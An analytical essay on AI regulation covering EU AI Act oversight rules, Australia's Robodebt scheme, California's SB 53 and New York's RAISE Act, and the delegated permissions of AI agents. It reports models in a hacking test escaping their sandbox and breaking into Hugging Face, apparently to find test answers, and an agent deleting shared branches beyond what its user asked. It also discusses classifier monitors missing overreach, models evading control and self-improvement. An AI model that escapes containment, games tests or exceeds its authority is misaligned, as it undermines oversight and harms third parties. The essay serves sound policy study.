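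Adding a human does not take a system off the high-risk list. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that only the system's intended purpose matters when it is classified. The list therefore includes systems that only advise, which makes it broader than Article 22 of the GDPR.

The Act then exempts some advisers. Under the wording in the European Commission's *Article 6*, a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". A system qualifies if its maker intends it to do one of the following:

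- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting applications by school grade;
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it; or
- prepare for an assessment, for example by indexing files.

A system can never qualify if it profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate or predict things such as their reliability or health.

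The Commission reads the exemption's four conditions as exhaustive, with no separate assessment of whether the system is dangerous. On this reading, the exemption's reference to a significant risk of harm mainly explains what the conditions are for, as the reference to "indiscriminate area effects" does in the treaty on cluster munitions, and does not add an outcome criterion. This makes the exemption easier to apply, and it also means that a bank cannot get its credit-scoring software exempted by showing that the software has never harmed anyone.

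The difficult cases concern how much software influences the person it advises. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page treats software that flags benefit claims for possible fraud as high-risk because a flag can cause delay, suspension or refusal, even though an official investigates each flagged claim. A chatbot that answers an official's legal questions about a particular claim is also high-risk, but one that only looks up facts, such as the claimant's age, is exempt.

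| System | GDPR Article 22 | AI Act high-risk rules |
|---|---|---|
| Software refuses an online loan by itself | Covered | Covered |
| Agency calculates a credit score that banks almost always follow | Covered since the SCHUFA ruling | Covered |
| Software flags benefit claims for an official to investigate | Probably not covered if the official really decides | Covered |
| Software summarises medical reports for an official | Not covered if the official really decides | Exempt if the official reviews the reports |

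The exemption for summaries is the weakest of these distinctions. A summary that omits one symptom can decide a claim for healthcare. The exemption is sound in principle, but the Commission relies on the official to check the reports, and the software makes this less likely because officials use summaries largely to avoid reading the reports.

The provider, usually the company that develops the system, decides whether an exemption applies. It must document its reasons, register the system, and give authorities the documents on request. The Commission's guidelines are still a draft and will not bind the courts.

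### Later dates and a duty to oversee

None of the high-risk requirements applies yet. They were due to start taking effect in August 2026, but an amending regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July. The rules for listed uses such as credit and benefits now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and late preparations by national authorities.

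A bank that installs credit-scoring software before December 2027 may avoid the rules as long as it does not significantly change the design. Public authorities must make existing systems comply by 2 August 2030. The amendments did not change the wording of the exemption, so they mainly delay the rules for these decisions and create an incentive to install software early.

The wording of the human oversight duty also stayed the same. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override the output, and stop the system. For systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although national law can waive this for police and border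 authorities.

This duty is more demanding than a rule that someone must click "approve", but it mostly guarantees that a person *can* intervene. Whether they do depends on their workload, their training and how staff who disagree with the computer are treated, all of which the employer controls. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. Another article of the Act does require employers to assign competent, trained people with the authority to intervene. Neither article specifies what share of mistakes the overseer must catch.

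### How Robodebt made debts

The Australian government's Robodebt scheme shows how an authority can automate a mistake along with a decision. From 2015 to 2019, the government tried to recover welfare payments from people it believed had under-reported their earnings. It compared the income recipients reported every fortnight with the tax office's total for the year, although the two measured different things.

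When the two did not match, the department asked the recipient to explain, often years after the job had ended. If the person did not reply or could not produce payslips, the system divided the annual income evenly over the 26 fortnights of the year, or over the period the employer had listed. It then treated the average as the person's actual earnings and calculated a debt.

Suppose a worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and then loses the job. For the other half, the worker claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight and truthfully reports no income. For simplicity, assume the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100.

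| | What happened | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Income for the year | A$26,000 | A$26,000 |
| Income in each fortnight on benefits | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Correct benefit per fortnight | A$500 | A$50 |
| Overpayment over 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$5,850 |

Averaging is accurate for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. But people often claim benefits because their income is irregular, so the department applied the method to the group it suited least. Australian law also based entitlement on the income of each fortnight, which an annual average cannot establish.

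Before automation, officials investigated about 20,000 discrepancies a year and could ask employers for payslips. The automated system started about 20,000 reviews a week at its peak and left recipients to find the evidence. The department added a recovery fee to many of the debts, sent some to private collectors and took money from people's tax refunds.

In 2021 Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court approved a settlement with the victims. According to the judgment, the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. The government refunded the money, cancelled the remaining debts and paid A$112 million in compensation. In 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

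A Royal Commission, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging did not fit the law, but the proposal that went to cabinet left out their warning. The inquiry also found that officials had misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigated the scheme in 2017. Two mothers gave evidence about sons who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts. Holmes recommended a legal framework for automated government decisions, a body to audit them, and publication of the rules and algorithms so that independent experts could check them.

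### What would have stopped it

An authority criterion that required an official to establish each debt from evidence could have stopped the automated phase before the first letter went out. It would have worked partly by slowing the process. At the old rate of 20,000 investigations a year, officials would have needed more than 21 years to reach 433,000 people, and someone would probably have noticed the problem before then.

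Requiring only human approval would have helped much less. In the first phase, in 2015, staff calculated debts by hand and also used averages. The mistake was in the instructions, so an attentive official who followed them would have produced the same debt as the computer.

Article 22 might not have stopped Robodebt either. Australian social security law already allowed a computer program to make decisions on the government's behalf, and recipients could ask an official to review a debt. An EU government with a similar law could have relied on the exception for decisions authorised by law, although a court might have found the safeguards inadequate. The AI Act would probably not have applied, because an AI system has to infer how to produce its output and Robodebt's central step was a division. The European Commission notes in its draft guidelines that an automated decision-making system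 is not necessarily an AI system.

An outcome criterion would have worked best if applied before the launch. The department had old files in which staff had obtained payslips, so it could have compared the averages with the real figures. If averaging produced a wrong debt in one in five cases, the chance of finding no mistakes in a random sample of 50 files would be about 1 in 70,000. The test would have taken little work and caught the error in the instructions, which an approving official would have missed.

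After the launch, a harm threshold would have depended on what the government counted. The average debt was about A$4,100, so a threshold of A$1 million per victim would never have applied. About 25,000 wrongful debts would have triggered a limit of A$100 million on their total, but only if someone had recognised them as wrongful, and the department recorded them as money saved. An agency that measures its own harm can mistake it for success, so an outcome criterion needs someone outside the agency to measure the harm.

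A legal challenge eventually stopped the scheme. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt it had claimed from Deanna Amato was unlawful, and it stopped relying on averages alone.

### Do human reviewers catch mistakes?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green compared 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms with research on how people use such tools. Green concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask, because they struggle to tell good recommendations from bad ones and their corrections often make decisions worse. Green also argued that a promise of oversight lets agencies adopt flawed software and blame front-line staff when it fails. Under Green's proposal, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm and show evidence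 that its oversight works before using the algorithm.

Later evidence mostly supports this. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. But when people alone were better than the AI alone, the combination tended to beat both.

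The EU's research centre tested oversight in two of the areas on the high-risk list. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,400 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI. Some were advised by a system that discriminated, and others by one programmed to be fair. The professionals were equally likely to follow either, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, which suggests that telling them about automation bias would not have been enough.

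Wilson and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *No Thoughts Just AI*. In their experiment, 528 people screened equally qualified candidates for 16 occupations with advice from a simulated AI. Without advice, or with unbiased advice, they chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, they favoured it too, up to 90 per cent of the time. The participants had no real vacancy to fill, and professional recruiters might be more careful. But because the candidates were equally good, no single recommendation was clearly a mistake. A reviewer who sees one file at a time may be unable to notice a bias that appears only across hundreds of them.

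Training does not reliably solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a small randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had already taken a course on using AI. Doctors given sound advice by a language model scored 84.9 per cent on diagnostic cases, while those whose advice contained deliberate errors in half of the cases scored 73.3 per cent. The doctors could ignore the advice, as Article 14 would require, and they knew that AI makes mistakes.

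Review can fail even when the reviewer is fairly good. For example, a reviewer might catch half of the wrong decisions but also overturn one in twenty of the correct ones.

| Decisions reviewed | Wrong before review | Mistakes corrected | New mistakes | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 by a poor program | 100 | 50 | 45 | 95 |
| 1,000 by a better program | 20 | 10 | 49 | 59 |
| 100 that people have appealed | 40 | 20 | 3 | 23 |

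The same reviewer who barely helps with the poor program almost triples the number of mistakes with the better one. Accuracy therefore becomes a weaker reason to require review of every decision as software improves, unless the reviewers improve too.

### Review as a right to an answer

Defenders of human review reply that accuracy is only part of its purpose. Someone who has lost a benefit may want to put their case to an official who can understand it and has to give reasons. The official can also take responsibility for the decision, which software cannot do. This resembles Asaro's argument about a defendant's right to a human judge. If the right is intrinsic, people keep it however low the software's error rate is.

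Human review lets people contest automated decisions, or makes someone responsible for them, only if the reviewer has time, information about how the software reached its result, and the power to change that result. A clerk who silently approves 300 refusals a day gives nobody a hearing, even though every decision has a human's name on it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they hardly control.

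Review after an appeal fits this purpose better and can be more accurate. In the example above, the reviewer reduced mistakes most effectively among appealed cases, because people who believe a decision is wrong are more likely to appeal and can supply facts the software lacked. But many people never appeal. Some Robodebt recipients paid because they assumed the government's figures were right, and others could not find a payslip from a job they had left years earlier.

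A successful appeal also does little for other people if the agency can ignore the tribunal's reasoning. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that an averaged income did not prove a debt, and he ruled the same way in several more cases that year. The department did not appeal, which would have taken the question to a higher level, and the tribunal did not publish the rulings. The department went on using averaged incomes to claim debts from other people for more than two and a half years.

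## Laws that set thresholds in deaths, injuries and dollars

California and New York have written laws aimed at catastrophes for companies that build the largest AI models. These laws define danger mainly by how many people a model could kill or injure and how much property it could destroy, so a law of this kind would not have applied to Robodebt, which claimed about A$4,100 from its average victim. They come closer to a pure outcome criterion than most AI law, but their definitions also depend on what the model was doing and, in some cases, on whether a human was supervising it.

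### More than 50 people or a billion dollars

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. "Frontier" models are the most advanced general-purpose ones. The law's central term is "catastrophic risk", which the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines by four conditions:

- The risk is "foreseeable and material".
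- The company's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will "materially contribute" to the harm.
- More than 50 people die or suffer serious injuries, or property losses and damage exceed $1 billion.
- The harm arises from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or commits certain crimes without meaningful human oversight. The crimes are cyberattacks and anything that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

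Deaths and serious injuries count together, so one death and 50 serious injuries are enough. The required causal link is fairly loose. A developer may have contributed materially even when the main cause is a terrorist who releases a virus that the developer's model helped to design. The definition excludes information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form. It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, probably including any lawful use of a model by the Pentagon. A fall in share prices does not count as lost property.

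When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, it referred to "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damages, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). In March 2026 she signed amendments that closely track California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended act instead uses "catastrophic risk", with California's figures of more than 50 people and $1 billion and its test of material contribution. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

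The EU's AI Act has a much lower threshold. It defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. One death is enough, whatever the system was doing. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents, as must providers of systems on the Act's high-risk list once the rules for those systems apply.

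### What a company has to do

The figure of 50 people does not determine which companies SB 53 covers. The law applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, which is a design criterion, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must:

- publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, use outside evaluators and protect their models from theft;
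- publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, normally every three months;
- report "critical safety incidents" to that office within 15 days, and tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury;
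- give employees an anonymous way to report dangers, and not retaliate against those who do.

New York requires incident reports within 72 hours rather than 15 days. The state's Department of Financial Services will run the system, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the amended act gives the department broad power to write further rules.

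Under SB 53, the state can fine a large developer up to $1 million, at most 0.2 per cent of its annual revenue, for failing to publish or report what the law requires, or to follow its own framework. The law does not forbid a company to release a model that poses a catastrophic risk, and causing the deaths is not itself a violation. SB 1047, a much stricter earlier bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener, would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Its penalties for actual harm would have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30 per cent for repeat offences. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

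### Crimes that nobody supervises

California's definition of catastrophic risk goes beyond a number of deaths, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explains why. After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, who advised lawmakers to concentrate on *marginal risk*, meaning danger beyond what society already accepts from older technology such as search engines. A search engine can lead someone to a list of deadly pathogens, but a frontier model might guide them through making a new one. A model that works with little or no human prompting might also commit crimes or evade control in ways that earlier software could not. Late amendments folded a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of catastrophic risk, which is probably why that definition fits so much into one sentence.

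The result is an authority criterion inside an outcome criterion. If an AI agent (a system that pursues a task by taking actions) attacks a hospital's network on its own initiative and 60 patients die, the attack meets the definition. The same attack probably wouldn't meet it if a criminal chose the model's every step, because a human would be supervising.

The distinction is defensible if the criminal is a skilled hacker who could have managed without the model. But according to the committee's own analysis, large cyberattacks used to require expertise that models now supply, so a model also adds risk when it helps an unskilled criminal. The definition covers help given to a human for chemical and biological weapons, and it is hard to see why it should not do the same for hacking.

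### The case for counting harm

The best argument for an outcome threshold is that lawmakers don't have to predict how the next dangerous AI system will work. In 2025 they could not list every way a model might kill more than 50 people, and any list of forbidden features would have gone out of date quickly. A threshold set in deaths applies however the system is built. It also leaves the choice of precautions to engineers, who may find that better monitoring prevents more harm than having a person approve each action.

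Such a threshold also exempts harmless systems. AI agents make many decisions without human approval, such as renaming files or rebooking a meeting room, and a strict authority rule would either cover all of them or need a long list of exceptions. These thresholds may have spread so easily partly because people who disagree about whether a machine should ever decide to kill can still agree that 60 deaths are a disaster. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with those of California and New York.

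SB 53 gives up some of this advantage by covering only models above a computing threshold. The committee's analysis describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers changed a drug-design system to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours, it generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents. That system was specialised and much smaller than a frontier model, so its developer would have no obligations under SB 53, however many people its molecules killed. Newsom similarly warned when he vetoed SB 1047 that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as large ones. The state must now review the definition of a frontier model every year, which could help with general-purpose models that need less computing, but the definition would still exclude specialised systems.

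### One accident, sixty accidents and a near miss

Three hypothetical events show how the definitions work. In each, the model is large enough for SB 53 to cover, and its developer earns more than $500 million a year.

In the first case, an agent that runs a city's waterworks miscalculates a chemical dose, and 60 people die in one night. In the second, a model that advises clinics on prescriptions handles kidney disease badly, and over a year 60 clinics each give one patient a fatal dose. In the third, a model breaks into a waterworks during an internal test and gains the ability to change the chemical dose, but an engineer disconnects it before anyone is hurt.

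| Event | Critical safety incident in California? | Serious incident in the EU? |
|---|---|---|
| One accident, 60 deaths | Probably not, unless the model escaped control | Yes |
| 60 accidents, one death each | Probably not | Yes, each one |
| Near miss | Only if the model deceived its developer in a way that showed greater catastrophic risk | Probably not |

The first result holds even though the accident easily exceeds the threshold, because the agent was not helping anyone make a weapon and was doing what its operators had asked, only badly. A careless human who did the same might be guilty of manslaughter, which is not on the list of crimes. If the agent had ignored an order to stop, the developer would have had to report the accident even if only one person had died, because "loss of control" that causes a death or bodily injury is itself a critical safety incident. SB 53 doesn't define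 "loss of control".

The 60 deaths caused by the prescribing model don't meet the "single incident" requirement. California could argue that they all came from one event, the release of a flawed model, but bad medical advice is also not among the kinds of conduct the law lists. Even many more deaths would not change this. If the flaw kills one patient in every million consultations, a model that handles 5 million a month will kill about 60 people a year, and one that handles 100 million a month will kill about 1,200, each in a separate consultation. Copies of a model share the same flaws, so these deaths have more in common than deaths in 60 car crashes with 60 different drivers.

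A legislature could fix this by adding up deaths from the same defect, much as car regulators do before ordering a recall. It would then need to compare that total with the deaths that would have occurred without the model. If doctors alone would have made 90 fatal mistakes in the same consultations and the model made 60, the model saved 30 lives, and a rule that withdrew it at the fifty-first death would do harm.

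### The near miss that happened

California had a near miss within seven months of SB 53 taking effect. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their safety filters off, in a closed environment. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models found an unknown flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to look for the test answers. Nobody was hurt. The state concluded that the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

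SB 53's exclusion for safety evaluations, which KQED gives as part of the reason for the gap, is narrower than its report suggests. The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm: a death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model, a death or injury after a loss of control, or harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises. The fourth is a model using "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get round controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The exclusion applies only to this fourth kind, and only if the test was designed to elicit that behaviour. OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI. The gap more likely exists because nobody was injured and because exploiting a software flaw may not count as deceiving anyone.

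Legislators had widened this gap with late amendments to SB 53. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, one amendment limited certain categories of incident to those "that actually result in harm". Others removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

The amendment on incidents defeats part of the law's purpose. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which lawmakers may entrench bad rules if they act early or leave people exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence, and near misses provide evidence with the least harm. Suppose one in 200 break-ins of this kind would end in a catastrophe. After 20 break-ins, there is still a 90 per cent chance that no catastrophe has happened, so an office that is told only about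 catastrophes will probably have received no reports. Requiring a report of every break-in would give the office 20 to learn from.

OpenAI, which had once opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to have developers monitor them for conduct that "could" get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This test has no casualty threshold, and a company could apply it on the day of a break-in. It would also produce more reports of trivial events, but reading an unnecessary report does much less harm than missing an important one. A higher threshold makes more sense for the power to shut a model down.

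### When a state can afford to wait

Shavell's 1984 comparison of liability and safety regulation helps explain which harms a state can leave to the courts. On Shavell's account, liability works best when the injurer knows more about the risk than a regulator does and when regulation would be expensive to administer. It works badly when the injurer could not pay for the harm or would probably escape a lawsuit. For a frontier developer, the strength of the case for liability seems to vary considerably across these four conditions.

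**Knowledge.** Developers know more about their models than any government does. According to the expert group's report, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, they "possess the most holistic information" about their models' capabilities and risks. This favours liability, because a developer that expects to pay for harm can choose better precautions than an official could prescribe. But a developer can know more than the government and still miss a risk, and it cannot weigh a risk it hasn't noticed. Hugging Face detected and stopped the July attack days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test. SB 53 also requires reports that give the state some of the developer's knowledge, which weakens the case for leaving precautions to the developer alone.

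**Ability to pay.** If each life is valued at $10 million, 51 deaths cost $510 million, about a year's revenue for the smallest company that SB 53 treats as large. This puts the threshold near the point where such a company could no longer pay, though the match is probably accidental. Larger developers could pay for 51 deaths but not for the worst cases. Suppose a developer with $50 billion in assets runs a one-in-1,000 risk of a pandemic that kills a million people. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company can lose only its assets, so its own expected loss is $50 million. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives it a reason to spend only 1/200 of what prevention is worth.

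**The chance of a lawsuit.** The families in the waterworks case would know whom to sue, because 60 deaths in one night would bring investigators to the control room. The families of the 60 clinic patients might never learn that software was involved. A pandemic would also be hard to trace, since investigators might never find the person who made the virus, let alone the model that person used. The single-incident requirement therefore fits this part of Shavell's analysis poorly, because it leaves out scattered deaths, which are the least likely to reach a court.

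A regulator has to be paid every year, while courts cost nothing until someone is harmed. For most products, this is a good reason to wait for harm before acting. But only a few companies train models above California's computing threshold, and many of them already published much of what the law requires. Checking on these developers is cheap compared with the harm at stake, though checking on the millions of people and businesses that use their models would not be.

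Waiting for harm before intervening is reasonable when a rich developer's agent deletes a customer's database, because the customer notices, knows whom to sue and can recover the loss. It is much less reasonable for a pandemic, which no developer could pay for, or for many small harms that nobody traces. SB 53 is aimed at catastrophes and mostly ignores the small, untraced harms. Even for catastrophes, it requires companies to describe their precautions but sets no minimum standard for them.

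### Imminent risk and the federal bill

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The fullest summary is Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damages. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

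Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine the companies and their models. The companies could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. A federal judge, not an agency, could halt the model, according to *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill* (BagheeraAltered, 2026).

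The numbers are California's, but they would do a different job. In SB 53 they determine what a company has to write about, and in the draft they would determine whether anyone could stop it. The word "imminent" matters more than the numbers. Consider two models:

| | Chance of disaster | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 per cent within a week | 60 | 54 |
| Model B | 2 per cent over three years | 1,000,000 | 20,000 |

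A judge could easily find that Model A poses an imminent risk. Model B is far more dangerous, but its developer could argue that a 2 per cent chance spread over three years is not imminent. Someone who gets a model's help with a pathogen may still need months in a laboratory, so the danger might not look imminent until long after the release. By then it may be too late to withdraw the model, especially if the developer has published it for anyone to download.

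*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) mainly argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, and arguably makes it legally harder than it is today to keep a dangerous model off the market. If "only" means what it appears to mean, the draft would rule out blocking a model on other grounds, which supports the objection. The draft would also override some state laws on disclosure and incident reporting, so it could undo parts of SB 53 before California repairs them. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates were "viscerally angry" and that Anthropic, whose spokesperson had called its proposals "sensible policies", agreed to revise the draft.

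It is reasonable to involve a judge, because blocking a product can ruin a company and an official with broad discretion might use that power against a firm the government dislikes. Anthropic had unusually good reason to worry about this, since it was already in court over its designation as a supply chain risk. But a judge can check the evidence even if the law does not require the danger to be imminent. Congress could let the government block a model after showing a court that the expected harm was large, even if the disaster was unlikely or some years away. The drawback is that the two sides would then argue about probabilities that nobody can estimate well. Requiring imminence avoids some of that argument, but only by excluding many of the worst risks.

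California officials have proposed going well beyond outcome thresholds, though their recommendations are not yet law. In November, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they recommended that the state set baseline safety standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development, expand incident reporting and be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. They also want the state to be able to cap "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Such a cap would be an authority criterion, because it would limit what a model may do by itself before anyone has been hurt.

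## AI agents that act with delegated permissions

California's proposed cap on recursive self-improvement would restrict one task that a model might do alone. Companies that use AI agents for everyday work have a harder drafting problem, because they want the agent to take thousands of useful steps that nobody has listed in advance. Rules can name a particular decision, such as attacking a person in a treaty or refusing a loan in Article 22. But Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, give the example of a user who says "book me a flight home that gets in before my daughter's recital". The agent must then choose how to meet that goal, including which airlines to compare and whether to pay extra for a flexible ticket.

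Rules about what an agent with delegated permissions may decide are hard to write because any list of forbidden steps will have gaps. It is also hard to apply rules based on harm, because the harm a step causes depends on the circumstances. Deleting a folder, for example, does no damage if there is another copy but may end a business if there isn't. In practice, developers combine the two approaches.

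### Permissions in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, reads and edits files, runs commands and connects to other computers. Its user delegates authority partly by deciding what it can reach. A *sandbox*, an isolated area of the computer, can keep a command away from other files and from the network. The user can also write rules that allow a particular command, forbid it or require a prompt. For actions that the rules leave open, Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes several settings:

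| Mode | What happens before a consequential action |
|---|---|
| Manual | A person approves most edits, commands and network connections |
| Accept edits | Claude edits files in the project folder freely but asks before most other commands |
| Plan | Claude proposes a plan and normally edits nothing until a person approves it |
| Auto | A second AI model, the *classifier*, reviews the action |
| Don't ask | The software refuses anything that would otherwise need a prompt |

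Another mode skips nearly all the checks. An agent that buys things would also need a spending limit, such as a payment card that declines any charge above $500.

Anthropic explains that the software around Claude enforces the permission rules. Instructions to the model affect what Claude tries to do, but not what the software permits. If a user types "don't push", meaning don't send code to a shared server, the classifier will block attempts to do so. But that instruction can disappear when the software condenses a long conversation, whereas a permission rule against pushing stays in force. An auditor can also check the rule in advance.

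Auto mode treats reversible and irreversible actions differently. By default, the classifier lets Claude delete jobs it created earlier in the same session, but blocks it from irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session. Before a command that could discard work, the software checks whether the project has uncommitted changes. A rule about which decisions Claude may make therefore depends partly on a prediction of harm.

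Auto mode also changes who gives approval. A strict authority criterion requires a human to make or approve each decision, but in auto mode a human approves only the general arrangement. Anthropic still made auto mode the default for many subscribers in August 2026, arguing that it prevents more harm than human approval does.

### A request to clean up old branches

Programmers keep versions of a project in "branches", some on their own computers and some on a shared server. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example, adapted from the company's internal incident log, in which a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". The agent found branches on the shared server that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the local ones. The log includes an incident in which an agent deleted branches on a shared server after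 misinterpreting an instruction.

Nobody was hurt, so a threshold set in deaths or billions of dollars would not have applied. A list of permitted tools would not have helped either, because the agent had legitimate access to the server. The dispute is about what the request authorised, which courts have long had to decide when one person acts for another. In the law of agency, the *principal* is the person who delegates, the *agent* acts for the principal, and *third parties* deal with the agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes three kinds of authority:

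- *Express actual authority* covers what the principal has told the agent to do.
- *Implied actual authority* covers what a court can infer from the circumstances, including steps reasonably incidental to the task. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) cites a case about an agent who had authority to hire workers for a remote chicken-processing plant. That authority extended to sorting out their housing and transport.
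- *Apparent authority*, also called ostensible authority, exists when the principal's words or conduct lead a third party reasonably to believe that the agent has authority, even if the agent has none.

The agent with the branches had express authority to clean up. Whether it had implied authority to delete shared work is debatable, since doing so is a usual but not a necessary part of tidying a project. Anthropic built the classifier to treat anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. To approve a blocked action, the user has to name both the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous, and the approval normally covers only that action. This causes more interruptions than a court's approach would, but a newly started agent may not know which files colleagues need, whereas an employee usually does.

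The narrow view is still hard to apply. In an early test, the classifier let through 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had consented to, so better forecasts of harm would not have prevented those mistakes.

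### The principal pays

Apparent authority protects people who deal with an agent without knowing the limits on its authority. Suppose a company tells its purchasing manager to spend no more than $1,000, and the manager orders $5,000 worth of printers from a seller who doesn't know about the limit. The company will usually have to pay, because the seller reasonably relied on the job title the company gave the manager. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that the law puts this risk on the principal, who is responsible for managing how much authority the agent appears to have.

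*The Bot Gave Away the Store* argues that the doctrine of apparent authority already covers promises made by a company's chatbot. In a similar case in 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable after its chatbot misinformed a customer about a fare, but the tribunal relied on negligent misrepresentation instead of apparent authority.

A principal can also be liable for injuries and other wrongs. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes the Restatement of Agency, an influential summary of American law, under which a principal is liable for an agent's harmful conduct if it falls within the agent's actual authority or the principal later ratifies it. Kolt suggests a similar rule, limited to foreseeable harm, for those who design, deploy or supervise AI agents. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) adds that a principal can be directly liable for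 failing to supervise. Agency law thus uses an authority test to decide who is liable for an outcome. A court can examine the disputed step afterwards, so nobody has to list every permitted step in advance.

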